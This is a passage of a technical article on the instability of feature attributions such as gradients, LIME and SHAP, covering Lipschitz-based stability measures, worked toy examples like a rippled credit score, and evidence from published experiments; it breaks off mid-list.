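# Unstable black-box models, hard-to-read feature attributions, and smoothing as a remedy

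## Feature attributions and what makes them stable or unstable

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input feature, that accompanies a single prediction of a machine-learning model. A positive number means the feature raised the prediction, a negative number means it lowered it, and the size gives the strength of the effect. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare this list with her knowledge of flu before acting on the prediction.

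People mostly want these lists for models that are too complicated to read directly, such as deep neural networks or large collections of decision trees. Many methods treat the model as a black box, a function $f$ that can be queried for outputs without looking at its inner workings. If an input has $d$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, its attribution is a vector $\phi(f, x)$ with $d$ entries, and the method that computes the vector is the explainer. This definition doesn't specify what it means for a feature to contribute, and explainers differ because their designers gave "contribute" different meanings.

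### Three explainers on one small model

A toy credit score is the product of two features, income $x_1$ and length of credit history $x_2$, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same function as a running example. In the units used here, the applicant has $x = (1, 1)$ and therefore a score of 1.

The simplest explainer is the gradient. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed explaining a classifier by the slope of its predicted probability at the input, so the attribution for feature $i$ is $\partial f / \partial x_i$. The sign shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output, and the absolute value shows how fast. In the toy score, $\partial f / \partial x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and likewise $\partial f / \partial x_2 = 1$, so the attribution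 is $(1, 1)$.

A gradient measures only how the output responds to a very small change in the input. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this limitation with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. The gradient there makes the feature look almost irrelevant, even though $x$ has already raised the output almost as far as it can.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, and it takes larger steps. It generates many altered copies of the input, queries the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the answers, with more weight on the copies that stay close to the original. The coefficients of the fitted formula are the attribution. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear function $g$ that minimises

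$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros that records which features the copy keeps, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated formulas. The weighting $\pi_x$ is a kernel that falls with the distance $D$ from the input being explained, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls.

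If removing a feature means setting it to zero, only four copies are possible for the toy score. The intact copy scores 1 and the other three score 0. The intact copy has weight 1, each copy with one feature missing has weight $w$, and the copy with both missing has weight $w^2$, where $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the bandwidth. Without a penalty, least squares gives both features the coefficient $1/(1+w)$. The coefficients approach $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ as the kernel widens and $(1, 1)$, which matches the gradient, as it narrows. The attribution the applicant sees therefore depends on the bandwidth, which the user chooses or the software sets by default.

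SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the features. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that count as present, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only those features take the applicant's values. With $N$ for the full set of features, feature $i$ receives

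$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The formula gives the average change in expected output when feature $i$ is added, where features are added one at a time and every order is equally likely. These averages, summed over all features, equal the difference between the applicant's prediction and the expected output with no features present.

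A model needs a value for every feature, so SHAP replaces absent features with draws from a reference distribution and averages the outputs. This gives $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X^*_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features and $X^*$ is the draw. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) describe the two usual choices of reference distribution in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*. A marginal reference draws the absent values from the whole population, regardless of the applicant's other features, while a conditional reference draws them only from cases that match the features present. The two agree when features are independent but can differ widely otherwise.

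Even in the toy score, the attributions depend on the reference point. Against $(0, 0)$, neither feature raises the score without the other, so each gets $\tfrac12$. Against $(1, 0)$, income is already at its reference value, so credit history gets the full attribution and the result is $(0, 1)$. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a formula that doesn't require coalitions, in which each feature receives its weight times its difference from the average, $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$. In general, exact computation requires $2^d$ values of $v$, so practical versions sample coalitions instead. One of them, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression with a kernel that makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

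So one applicant and one score have produced the attributions $(1,1)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, $(0,1)$ and a range in between. This disagreement is between explainers, or between settings of one explainer, and it can arise at a single input. Instability, by contrast, occurs when one explainer with fixed settings gives very different attributions for two nearly identical inputs.

### One dollar of income

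Suppose a lender scores applicants by income alone, with $s(x) = 0.01x + 0.1\sin(\pi x)$, where $x$ is income in dollars. An extra 10,000 dollars adds 100 points. The sine term never changes the score by more than a tenth of a point, which is too little to see on a plot of the scores.

An applicant who earns 50,000 dollars scores 500.00, and one who earns 50,001 dollars scores 500.01. The slope of the score at income $x$ is $0.01 + 0.1\pi\cos(\pi x)$, so the gradient attribution for income is $+0.324$ points per dollar for the first applicant and $-0.304$ for the second. The first applicant would conclude that earning more raises the score, and the second that it lowers the score by about as much.

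Each number is the correct slope at its own point, so the reader can't dismiss either as a mistake. An applicant who wants to know whether a raise would improve her score gets an answer that holds only for a fraction of a dollar, and the list doesn't show that the opposite answer applies to a nearly identical applicant. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) observes that users often assume an explanation for one input also covers similar-looking inputs. Without that assumption, an attribution would be of little use to anyone planning to change their inputs.

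SHAP attributions barely move in this example because they compare outputs, and the output changed by only a hundredth of a point. They reverse when the output jumps. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues use a model that returns $2x_2^2$ when $x_1 > 0$ and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. With $x_2 = 2$ and independent standard normal references for both features, the Shapley values are $(3.75, 3.75)$ on the positive side of the boundary and $(-3.75, -0.75)$ on the other. If $x_1$ is income measured from a lender's cut-off, a one-dollar difference in income can flip the signs of both attributions.

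A model is locally unstable where small changes to the input greatly change its output or slope, and an attribution is locally unstable where such changes greatly alter its entries.

### Putting a number on instability

The standard tool is the Lipschitz constant. A function is Lipschitz if the change in its output never exceeds some fixed multiple of the change in its input, and the constant is the smallest multiple that works. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, apply the idea to attributions, but only within a small ball around the explained input, since nobody expects two very distant inputs to share an explanation. Their local estimate is

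$$\hat L(x) = \max_{0 < \|y - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f,y)\|}{\|x - y\|}.$$

Replacing $\phi$ with $f$ measures the stability of the model instead. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, $y$ ranges only over actual data points within distance $\epsilon$.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by at most a radius $r$:

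$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(f,y) - \phi(f,x)\|.$$

For the lender's rippled score at 50,000 dollars, with a radius of one dollar, the max-sensitivity of the gradient is 0.628, and this largest change occurs exactly one dollar away. The local Lipschitz estimate is about 0.72 and comes from a point about 74 cents away, where the attribution has changed a little less but over a shorter distance. Max-sensitivity cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant times the radius.

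A function that changes abruptly can be continuous without being Lipschitz. Continuity requires the change in output to shrink to zero as the change in input does, but it doesn't limit the ratio between them. The Lipschitz condition requires that ratio to stay below a fixed bound. The function $\sqrt{|x|}$ is continuous at zero, but a step from 0 to 0.0001 raises it by 0.01, which is a hundred times the step, and a step from 0 to 0.00000001 raises it by ten thousand times the step. The ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks, so the function is not Lipschitz.

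A function's gradient can change abruptly even when its output does not. For example, $f(x) = |x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ at zero. Neural networks often consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, and each unit can add a similar kink. Yeh and colleagues note that the gradient of such a network may have an infinite local Lipschitz constant, while max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions are bounded. That makes max-sensitivity easier to estimate by sampling nearby inputs. It is also a looser requirement. Subhash and colleagues point out that a limit on max-sensitivity still allows the explanation to jump within the radius, whereas a limit on the local Lipschitz constant forces explanations to converge as the inputs do.

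No value of either measure counts as stable for every purpose. An explainer that returned the same attributions for every input would score zero, so a score of zero is not desirable in itself. Yeh and colleagues therefore pair max-sensitivity with infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts the model's responses.

### Three causes of a changing attribution

If the sign of income's attribution flips between two nearly identical files, a loan officer cannot tell from the attribution lists alone what caused it. The model caused the flip in the rippled score, but the same flip can occur with a linear model.

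Attributions can be unstable because the explainer itself is noisy. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant and the same model give somewhat different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 paper on uncertainty in LIME, warns that the fitting procedure involves several sources of uncertainty. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) usually runs the method 100 times per input to show the spread. It also proves that for any bounded model, with the penalty left out, the coefficients converge to a fixed vector as the number of copies grows, although a narrow kernel can make the number required impractical. Sampled Shapley values are noisy too, and drawing more feature orders reduces the noise, since the variance of the simplest estimator is inversely proportional to the number drawn. Running the explainer twice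 on the same input is an easy way to check for this kind of instability.

The explainer's design can also add jumps. By default, LIME for tabular data divides each numerical feature into four bins with equal shares of the data, and the linear fit uses only whether each feature of a copy falls in the same bin as the applicant's. LIME must then draw actual numbers from the bins to query the model, which adds further randomness, as *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the explanation consequently depends only on which bins the input occupies. Apart from noise, two applicants get the same list if they fall in the same bins, but they can get quite different lists if a bin edge separates them, however close they are.

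Their result for linear models makes the jump easy to compute. If the model multiplies feature $j$ by $\lambda_j$ and there are $p$ bins, the coefficient tends to

$$\beta_j = \lambda_j \cdot \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b=1}^{p}\bigl(\tilde\mu_{j,b^*} - \tilde\mu_{j,b}\bigr),$$

where $\tilde\mu_{j,b}$ is the mean of the values LIME draws in bin $b$ and $b^*$ is the applicant's bin. Remove the ripple from the lender's score, so that every dollar adds exactly 0.01 points, and let incomes spread evenly from 0 to 100,000 dollars. The bin means are 12,500, 37,500, 62,500 and 87,500. An applicant on 50,000 dollars falls in the second bin and gets an income attribution of about $-167$ points. One more dollar puts her in the third bin, and the attribution becomes $+167$. SHAP, with the same population as its reference, moves from 0 to 0.01.

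Rerunning LIME does not reveal this flip, because every run reproduces it, and drawing more copies only makes it sharper. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that the flip could explain some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured in LIME. Thinner bins lose less detail, and users can also turn binning off.

Those repairs don't help with the rippled score. Its gradient involves no random draws or bins, but it still changes sign within a dollar because the model's slope does. From here on, the subject is this kind of instability, which starts in the model and passes into the attribution.

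## How an unstable model makes attributions hard to read

The lender's score changed the sign of its slope within a dollar because of a ripple too small to see. A simpler function of the same kind lets us trace the flip step by step. Let $x$ run from 0 to 1, and let

$$f(x) = x + 0.05\sin(100x).$$

The prediction is always within 0.05 of $x$, so its graph looks like a slightly fuzzy diagonal line. But its slope, $1 + 5\cos(100x)$, is 6 at $x = 0$ and $-4$ at $x = 0.0314$. Between those two points the prediction rises from 0 to 0.0314, as it would without the ripple.

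At $x = 0$, a reader of the gradient would conclude that the feature raises the prediction six times as fast as the diagonal does, and at $x = 0.0314$, that it lowers the prediction. The slope is negative at about 44% of all inputs. Yet increasing $x$ by more than 0.1 from any starting point raises the prediction, because the ripple can lower it by at most 0.1.

### How a small ripple makes a large gradient

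A ripple $a\sin(kx)$, with height $a$ and frequency $k$, has the slope $ak\cos(kx)$. Differentiation multiplies the height by the frequency, so here the slope swings by $0.05 \times 100 = 5$ on either side of the trend's slope. A ripple with a hundredth of the height and a hundred times the frequency, $0.0005\sin(10{,}000x)$, would give the same range of slopes, from $-4$ to 6. Testing a model's accuracy therefore can't rule out the problem. A model could match the true relationship to within 0.05% of its range and still slope the wrong way at 44% of inputs.

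Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, extend the point to models in general. Under mild conditions, any function is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency. The gradient is therefore a high-pass filter, which strengthens fast variation relative to slow. In some explainers, which square the gradients, the weight on each wave grows with the square of its frequency.

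Frequency also determines how quickly the attribution changes from one input to the next. The rate is the second derivative, which for the ripple is $-ak^2\sin(kx)$ and reaches 500 in size. Near $x = 0.0157$, where the slope happens to equal the trend's slope of 1, a step of 0.001 halves it. For a model with many features, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give the corresponding approximation for a small shift $\delta$:

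$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. In a linear model it is zero, so every input has the same gradient. Limiting the size of the Hessian limits how much a gradient explanation can change for a given change in the input. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) bases a remedy on this.

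Having many features can make the gradient less stable. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a model with a single unit, $g(w^\top x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $g$ is a curved function. Suppose its inputs are 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01. Moving one pixel by 0.001 shifts the weighted sum by only 0.00001, but moving every pixel by 0.001 in the direction of its weight shifts the sum by 0.1, ten thousand times as far, without visibly changing any pixel. Because $g$ is curved, the larger shift can change the gradient much more. In this model all the entries of the gradient grow or shrink together, so their ranking stays the same, but larger networks can also reorder them. The shift that most disturbs the gradient need not disturb the prediction. On 1,000 small photographs, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most disturbed the gradient was roughly perpendicular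 to the direction that most disturbed the prediction.

The Hessian can't capture the instability of a network of ReLU units, because the second derivatives are zero between the network's kinks and all the instability is at the kinks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tested whether these kinks make gradient maps of images look grainy. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, they trained networks that differed only in how sharply their units bend. They used three image collections, one of them at two resolutions, and ten random starts for each setting. On average, sharper bends gave grainier maps in all four cases. The grain therefore came from the function the network had learned, and the explainer represented that function correctly.

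### Why Shapley values respond differently

Shapley values are calculated from differences between outputs, so the ripple barely changes them here, as with the lender. With one feature and a reference distribution spread evenly from 0 to 1, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction. For the rippled function that is $x - 0.5 + 0.05\sin(100x)$, to within 0.0001, so the ripple changes it by at most 0.05. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.0314$, the gradient falls from 6 to $-4$, while the Shapley value only goes from $-0.50$ to $-0.47$.

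The same reasoning works for any number of features $d$. A Shapley value is an average of differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, and each $v$ is itself an average of model outputs. A ripple that never changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$ therefore changes each $v$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and each attribution by at most $2\varepsilon$, whatever its frequency. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that if the outputs of two models never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the distance between their vectors of Shapley attributions for the same input is at most $2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$. The two models here are the function with the ripple and the function without it. Gradients have no such bound, because the slopes of the two functions can differ by any amount.

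The Shapley value still varies at close range. In the one-feature example it rises and falls exactly as steeply as the model does, by up to 6 units per unit of $x$, while the gradient changes by up to 500. In general, the model's slope determines how fast Shapley values change, and its second derivative determines how fast gradients change. Lin and colleagues therefore need a Lipschitz model to guarantee stable Shapley values, whereas a guarantee for gradients needs the model's gradient to be Lipschitz. Sarpong and Commey list Lipschitz stability among the axioms that researchers have proposed for attributions, and note that raw gradients violate it in practice. The rippled function's gradient formally satisfies the axiom, because 500 is a finite constant, but a reader needs the constant to be small.

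Attribution maps of image classifiers fit this contrast. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) compares attribution methods on one image network and finds that maps from methods that use the model's gradients vary much more at fine scales than maps from methods that only query its outputs. This evidence is only suggestive, because query-based methods often cover whole patches of an image at a time, which by itself removes fine detail.

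Shapley values lose their advantage where the output jumps, as it did at the lender's cut-off. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of cut-offs and returns a fixed output for each group, so its output is constant except where it jumps. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) proves that a tree model's Shapley values, with a marginal reference, are constant within each cell of a grid set by the model's cut-offs, and can change only at the cell borders.

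The attributions can also jump where the prediction does not. Suppose a tree checks income first, rejects everyone below the income cut-off, and approves the rest only if their credit history is long enough. Half the population clears each cut-off, independently of the other. Two low-income applicants differ by one day of credit history, which puts one just below the history cut-off and the other just above it. The tree rejects both for their income and never checks their history. Their attributions for income and history are nevertheless

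- $(-\tfrac18, -\tfrac18)$ for the applicant with the slightly shorter history, and
- $(-\tfrac38, +\tfrac18)$ for the applicant with the slightly longer one.

The Shapley formula also uses the tree's output for each applicant with her income replaced by other people's incomes. Many of those incomes are above the first cut-off, and then the day of credit history determines the output. Two applicants can therefore have the same prediction but different attributions.

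### A guarantee for smooth models

If jumps and steep slopes in the model cause the trouble, a model without them should have stable Shapley values. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove a theorem to this effect. A plain Lipschitz condition would be too strict for most trained models, since a single steep spot anywhere breaks it, so they allow for exceptions. They draw two inputs $x$ and $x'$ at random from the data distribution and consider only pairs within a radius $r$ of each other. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz, with constant $L$, if

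$$\Pr\bigl[\,|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|_p \;\big|\; \|x - x'\|_p \le r\,\bigr] \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of exceptions, and $p$ selects the measure of distance, with $p = 2$ for ordinary straight-line distance. Their measure for explainers has the same form. The astuteness of an explainer is the probability that two nearby inputs have attributions no further apart than $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs:

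$$A_{r,\lambda} = \Pr\bigl[\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_p \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|_p \;\big|\; \|x - x'\|_p \le r\,\bigr].$$

An astuteness of 1 means every nearby pair passes. By the theorem, if the model is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant $L$ at radius $r$, then SHAP has astuteness of at least $1 - \beta$ for $\lambda = 2d^{1/p}L$, where $\beta \ge \alpha$.

The proof is short. Khan and colleagues treat a feature as absent by setting it to zero. Write $x_S$ for the input $x$ with every feature outside the set $S$ at zero, and $w_S$ for the weights in the Shapley formula. Subtract the formula for $x'$ from the formula for $x$ and group the terms in which the same features are present. The triangle inequality then gives

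$$|\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')| \le \sum_S w_S\,|f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x'_{S\cup\{i\}})| + \sum_S w_S\,|f(x_S) - f(x'_S)|.$$

The weights add up to 1, so neither sum can exceed the largest difference it averages. If $S^*$ is the set of present features for which the two outputs differ most, the right-hand side is at most $2\,|f(x_{S^*}) - f(x'_{S^*})|$. Setting the same features to zero in both inputs can't move them further apart, so the Lipschitz condition limits the change in each attribution to $2L\|x - x'\|_p$. There are $d$ attributions, so the whole list changes by at most $2d^{1/p}L\|x - x'\|_p$ in the $p$-norm.

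The proof is weakest where it applies the Lipschitz condition to masked inputs. The condition was stated for pairs of real inputs, but masking can produce an applicant with zero income and a twenty-year credit history, who may never occur in the data. To cover this gap, a lemma assumes that the data distribution extends to masked inputs and concludes that the share of exceptions there is some $\beta$ no smaller than $\alpha$, which approaches $\alpha$ when real inputs almost never contain exact zeros. But the argument for the lemma counts a masked pair as an exception only if the original pair was one, which can undercount exceptions. In the approval tree, two close applicants on opposite sides of the history cut-off always get different attributions, but they get different predictions only if their income clears the first cut-off, which is true of half of them. For a small radius, the attributions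 therefore break the bound about twice as often as the predictions do. Anyone who wants to rely on the guarantee should test the model's smoothness on masked inputs directly.

Lin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by making the stronger assumption that the model is Lipschitz everywhere, without exceptions, even for impossible applicants. With fixed replacement values or a marginal reference, they get the same constant for straight-line distance, $2\sqrt{d}\,L$. Zeren Tan and Yang Tian, working independently of Khan and colleagues, also used a condition without exceptions.

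The choice of reference distribution also affects stability. With a conditional reference, the distribution of replacement values changes with the applicant, so Lin and colleagues replace $L$ with $L + 2BM$, where $B$ limits the size of the model's output and $M$ measures how quickly that distribution shifts. For two standardised, normally distributed features, $M$ is 0 by their formula if the features are independent, about 1.5 if their correlation is 0.9, and about 5 if it is 0.99. Near-duplicate features can therefore make conditional Shapley values unstable even when the model is smooth. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) also concludes that SHAP is guaranteed to be continuous only with a smooth model, a regular reference distribution and a stable estimation procedure. Without them, an arbitrarily small change in the input can make the attributions jump.

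### Tests on constrained networks

Khan and colleagues tested the idea by training the same four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on its Lipschitz constant. Whenever a training step pushed a layer's weights over the limit, the procedure pulled them back. They measured the astuteness of SHAP and two other explainers, RISE and CXPlain. RISE averages the model's output over random masks that leave a given feature in place, and CXPlain estimates how much the prediction suffers when one feature is missing. In all cases, the strongly constrained network reached an astuteness of 1 at a smaller $\lambda$ than the other two networks.

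The strong constraint was expensive. Test accuracy on the two image datasets was as follows.

| | No constraint | Weak constraint | Strong constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 49.7% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

On both datasets, the weak constraint reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point and the strong one by about 17 points. Few users would accept a loss that large to get a steadier explanation.

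Astuteness can also rise without making attributions easier to read. If a developer divides every output of a model by ten, the Shapley values and the distances between them also shrink tenfold. Astuteness at a given $\lambda$ can't fall and may rise, but the signs and rankings at each input don't change, so any that flipped between neighbouring inputs still do. Some of the improvement in constrained networks may come from smaller attributions.

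Lin and colleagues provide evidence that shrinkage is only part of the explanation. They trained networks with increasing weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that also tends to lower the Lipschitz constant. On MNIST and a dataset of 4,898 white wines with 11 features, Shapley values changed less as weight decay increased, at all four sizes of input shift. The trend was similar when they compared attributions by correlation, which ignores overall size. Weight decay had little effect on accuracy on these two datasets, though large amounts reduced a bigger network's accuracy on photographs.

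In a further experiment, Khan and colleagues compared the astuteness they observed with the minimum that their theorem predicts. They estimated $L$ and $\alpha$ for four kinds of model on seven datasets, plotted astuteness against $\lambda$, and took the area under the curve, scaled so that 1 is the maximum. The observed area was above the predicted minimum every time, but often far above it:

- For SHAP on a four-layer network trained on MNIST, they observed 0.992 and predicted at least 0.469.
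- For a support vector machine on a synthetic dataset called Orange Skin, they observed 0.945 and predicted at least 0.184.
- For a linear classifier on the same synthetic data, the figures were close, at 0.994 and 0.950.

These results provide little information about nearly identical inputs. The radius $r$ was the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as close. Two applicants at that distance could differ a great deal, and a model whose output changes sharply between nearly identical applicants could still score well if such changes are rare among all the pairs. Also, the SHAP values for the neural networks came from a gradient-based approximation, while the theorem concerns exact values.

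### Instability that the theorem doesn't settle

The theorem sets a loose upper limit on how fast attributions can change. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, $2\sqrt{d}$ is 56, so attributions can change at up to 56 times the model's Lipschitz constant. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley formula $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$ implies that their rate of change never exceeds the constant.

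An explainer with a smaller limit is not necessarily steadier. RISE adds up outputs instead of differences, so its constant, $d^{1/p}L$, is half that of SHAP. But when Khan and colleagues compared the three explainers, RISE was consistently the least astute. They also compared SHAP with LIME on a dataset of home-equity credit applications, and which explainer scored higher depended on the model. With a neural network, LIME scored 0.506 and SHAP 0.130. With logistic regression, a much simpler and smoother model, LIME scored 0.045 and SHAP 0.177.

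An unstable model can also have stable attributions. The gradient of a decision tree is zero everywhere except at the cut-offs, where it doesn't exist, so it is stable but useless as an explanation. In a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a jump in the income term doesn't change the Shapley value for credit history.

However, if the model is unstable, the full list of Shapley values must be somewhat unstable too. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that the values add up to the prediction minus a constant. So if each attribution changes by at most $\varepsilon_j$ across some region, the prediction can change by at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_d$ there. Faithful Shapley values can spread a jump in the prediction over several features, but a jump of 0.6 in a model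 with three features must still change at least one attribution by 0.2 or more.

The theorem doesn't cover gradients, because a function with a small Lipschitz constant can still change slope abruptly, as $|x|$ does at zero. The rippled function has a Lipschitz constant of 6, and a faster, lower ripple could keep that constant while its slope changed sign at points arbitrarily close together. Training a network to have a small Lipschitz constant makes its gradients smaller but doesn't necessarily make their signs more reliable.

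A stable Shapley value can still mislead. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) construct Lipschitz continuous regression models whose SHAP scores they judge unsatisfactory, because the scores could mislead someone making a decision. Khan and colleagues themselves warn that robustness can conflict with correctness, and they treat robustness as one part of a trustworthy explanation.

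### An attribution that holds only at one point

The attribution at $x = 0$ correctly gives the rippled function's slope as 6, but the slope stays between 5 and 6 only until $x$ reaches 0.0064. A user who relied on it to estimate the effect of raising $x$ from 0 to 1 would expect the prediction to rise by 6, but it would rise by 0.97. In a smooth model, the same number would describe the whole neighbourhood, but a user can't tell from the attribution whether the model is smooth. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola worry that a single attribution may be too brittle to learn from and may create a false sense of understanding.

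The difficulty grows when a reader uses one person's attributions to understand how the model treats other people. In one of the datasets that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues examined, an individual had a positive Shapley value for age and a negative one for education, but the averages among similar people had the opposite signs. Someone who inferred from this individual's values how the model treats similar people would have got the sign wrong for both features.

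An applicant who spends a year acting on an attribution from an unstable model may also find that it no longer applies when she returns, because the lender has since updated the model. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) studied how far gradients move when developers retrain a model on slightly different data. Their theory links larger movements to a larger Lipschitz constant and to more sharply curved units. Keeping both the constant and the curvature small is sufficient for stability but not necessary. On a dataset that classifies countries by life expectancy, retraining changed the gradients by 0.201 on average without weight decay and by 0.010 with weight decay of 0.01, though part of the drop may reflect smaller gradients overall.

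Günther and colleagues describe how this affects a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, the Shapley value of age is $-0.22$, and the doctor would expect other patients of about that age to have similar values. A plot across the dataset shows that most patients around 43 do, with values between $-0.3$ and $-0.1$. The expectation fails in another of their examples, where the patient's 50 nearest neighbours include people of almost the same age whose values for age have opposite signs.

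Even stable values would not support every conclusion the doctor might draw. In a third example, the Shapley values for age rise smoothly from younger to older patients, but when Günther and colleagues raise the patient's age and hold everything else fixed, the predicted risk falls. The attributions of the other features also change with age, and a plot for age alone omits them. The doctor could read such a plot as the effect of growing older only if the model were at least approximately additive near her patient, meaning that the effect of age there hardly depends on the other features. She cannot check this from the single value of $-0.22$, or even tell whether that value would hold for the next patient of the same age.

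## Measurements of instability, and how much of it the model causes

To test whether a patient's attribution would hold for a similar patient, we have to compute attributions for her near neighbours too and find the one that differs most from hers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) did this for seven explainers, and later work on stability regularly cites their results.

### A search for the worst neighbour

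Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's local Lipschitz estimate takes the largest ratio over all neighbours of an input. Trying every neighbour is impossible, so they used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new neighbour based on the ratios found so far. Each feature could move by at most 0.1. The search had 200 tries per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. It can miss the neighbour with the largest ratio, so for an explainer without random draws the estimate is a lower bound on the true maximum. The bound is looser with 40 tries than with 200.

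They began with an illustration on artificial data with two features. LIME and SHAP gave fairly stable explanations for a linear classifier. For a two-layer neural network, the explanations varied considerably between some neighbouring inputs, and the two explainers often disagreed. Only the model changed, which suggests that it caused the instability. But the illustration shows only a few points, and the later measurements did not repeat the comparison.

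Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also trained random forests on standard tabular benchmark datasets. They tested only LIME and SHAP on these, since the other five explainers need access to a network's internals. In the Boston house-price data, they found two extremely close inputs with considerably different explanations. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its Shapley values can jump at the trees' cut-offs. The instability estimate for an input therefore depends heavily on how close the input is to a cut-off.

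They explained a neural network's predictions on images of handwritten digits before and after adding faint noise. The predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably. The changes were sometimes dramatic for LIME and for occlusion, which blanks out parts of the image. Across their experiments, they judged explainers that only query the model to be less stable than those that use its gradients.

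This ordering is surprising, because a small ripple in a model can reverse its gradient while leaving its Shapley values almost unchanged. One reason for the ordering is that LIME explains images in patches and keeps only a few of them, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought made it especially sensitive. Another is that LIME and sampled SHAP are noisy, and the estimate counts noise as instability. Computing a gradient involves no random sampling, so the evidence from gradients is easier to interpret.

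### Evidence from gradients

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also searched for the worst neighbours of a few photographs, using a ResNet, a common type of deep image network. The altered copy of a bull mastiff photograph looks almost the same to a person, and the network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308. The gradient map still changed markedly. The explainer has no randomness, so the network's slope must have changed.

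In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) added a random pattern, too faint for a person to notice, to an image and moved from the original to the noisy version in small steps. At each step they computed how strongly the class score responded to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel, divided by the largest response anywhere in the image, and plotted the results. The division cancels any change that affects all pixels equally, so the plot shows the pixel's importance relative to the others. All three curves fluctuate sharply, although the network classified every image on the path correctly.

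One pixel is not enough to show how common such fluctuations are. Smilkov and colleagues treated the link between fluctuating slopes and grainy maps as a conjecture that needed more evidence. In 2025, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues provided some of that evidence when they found in experiments that networks with sharper bends gave grainier maps.

Ghorbani and colleagues measured the effect on 512 photographs that a network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly. They shifted each pixel up or down at random by 8 levels, on a scale that normally has 256, and compared the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after. They did this for three explainers:

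- the plain gradient;
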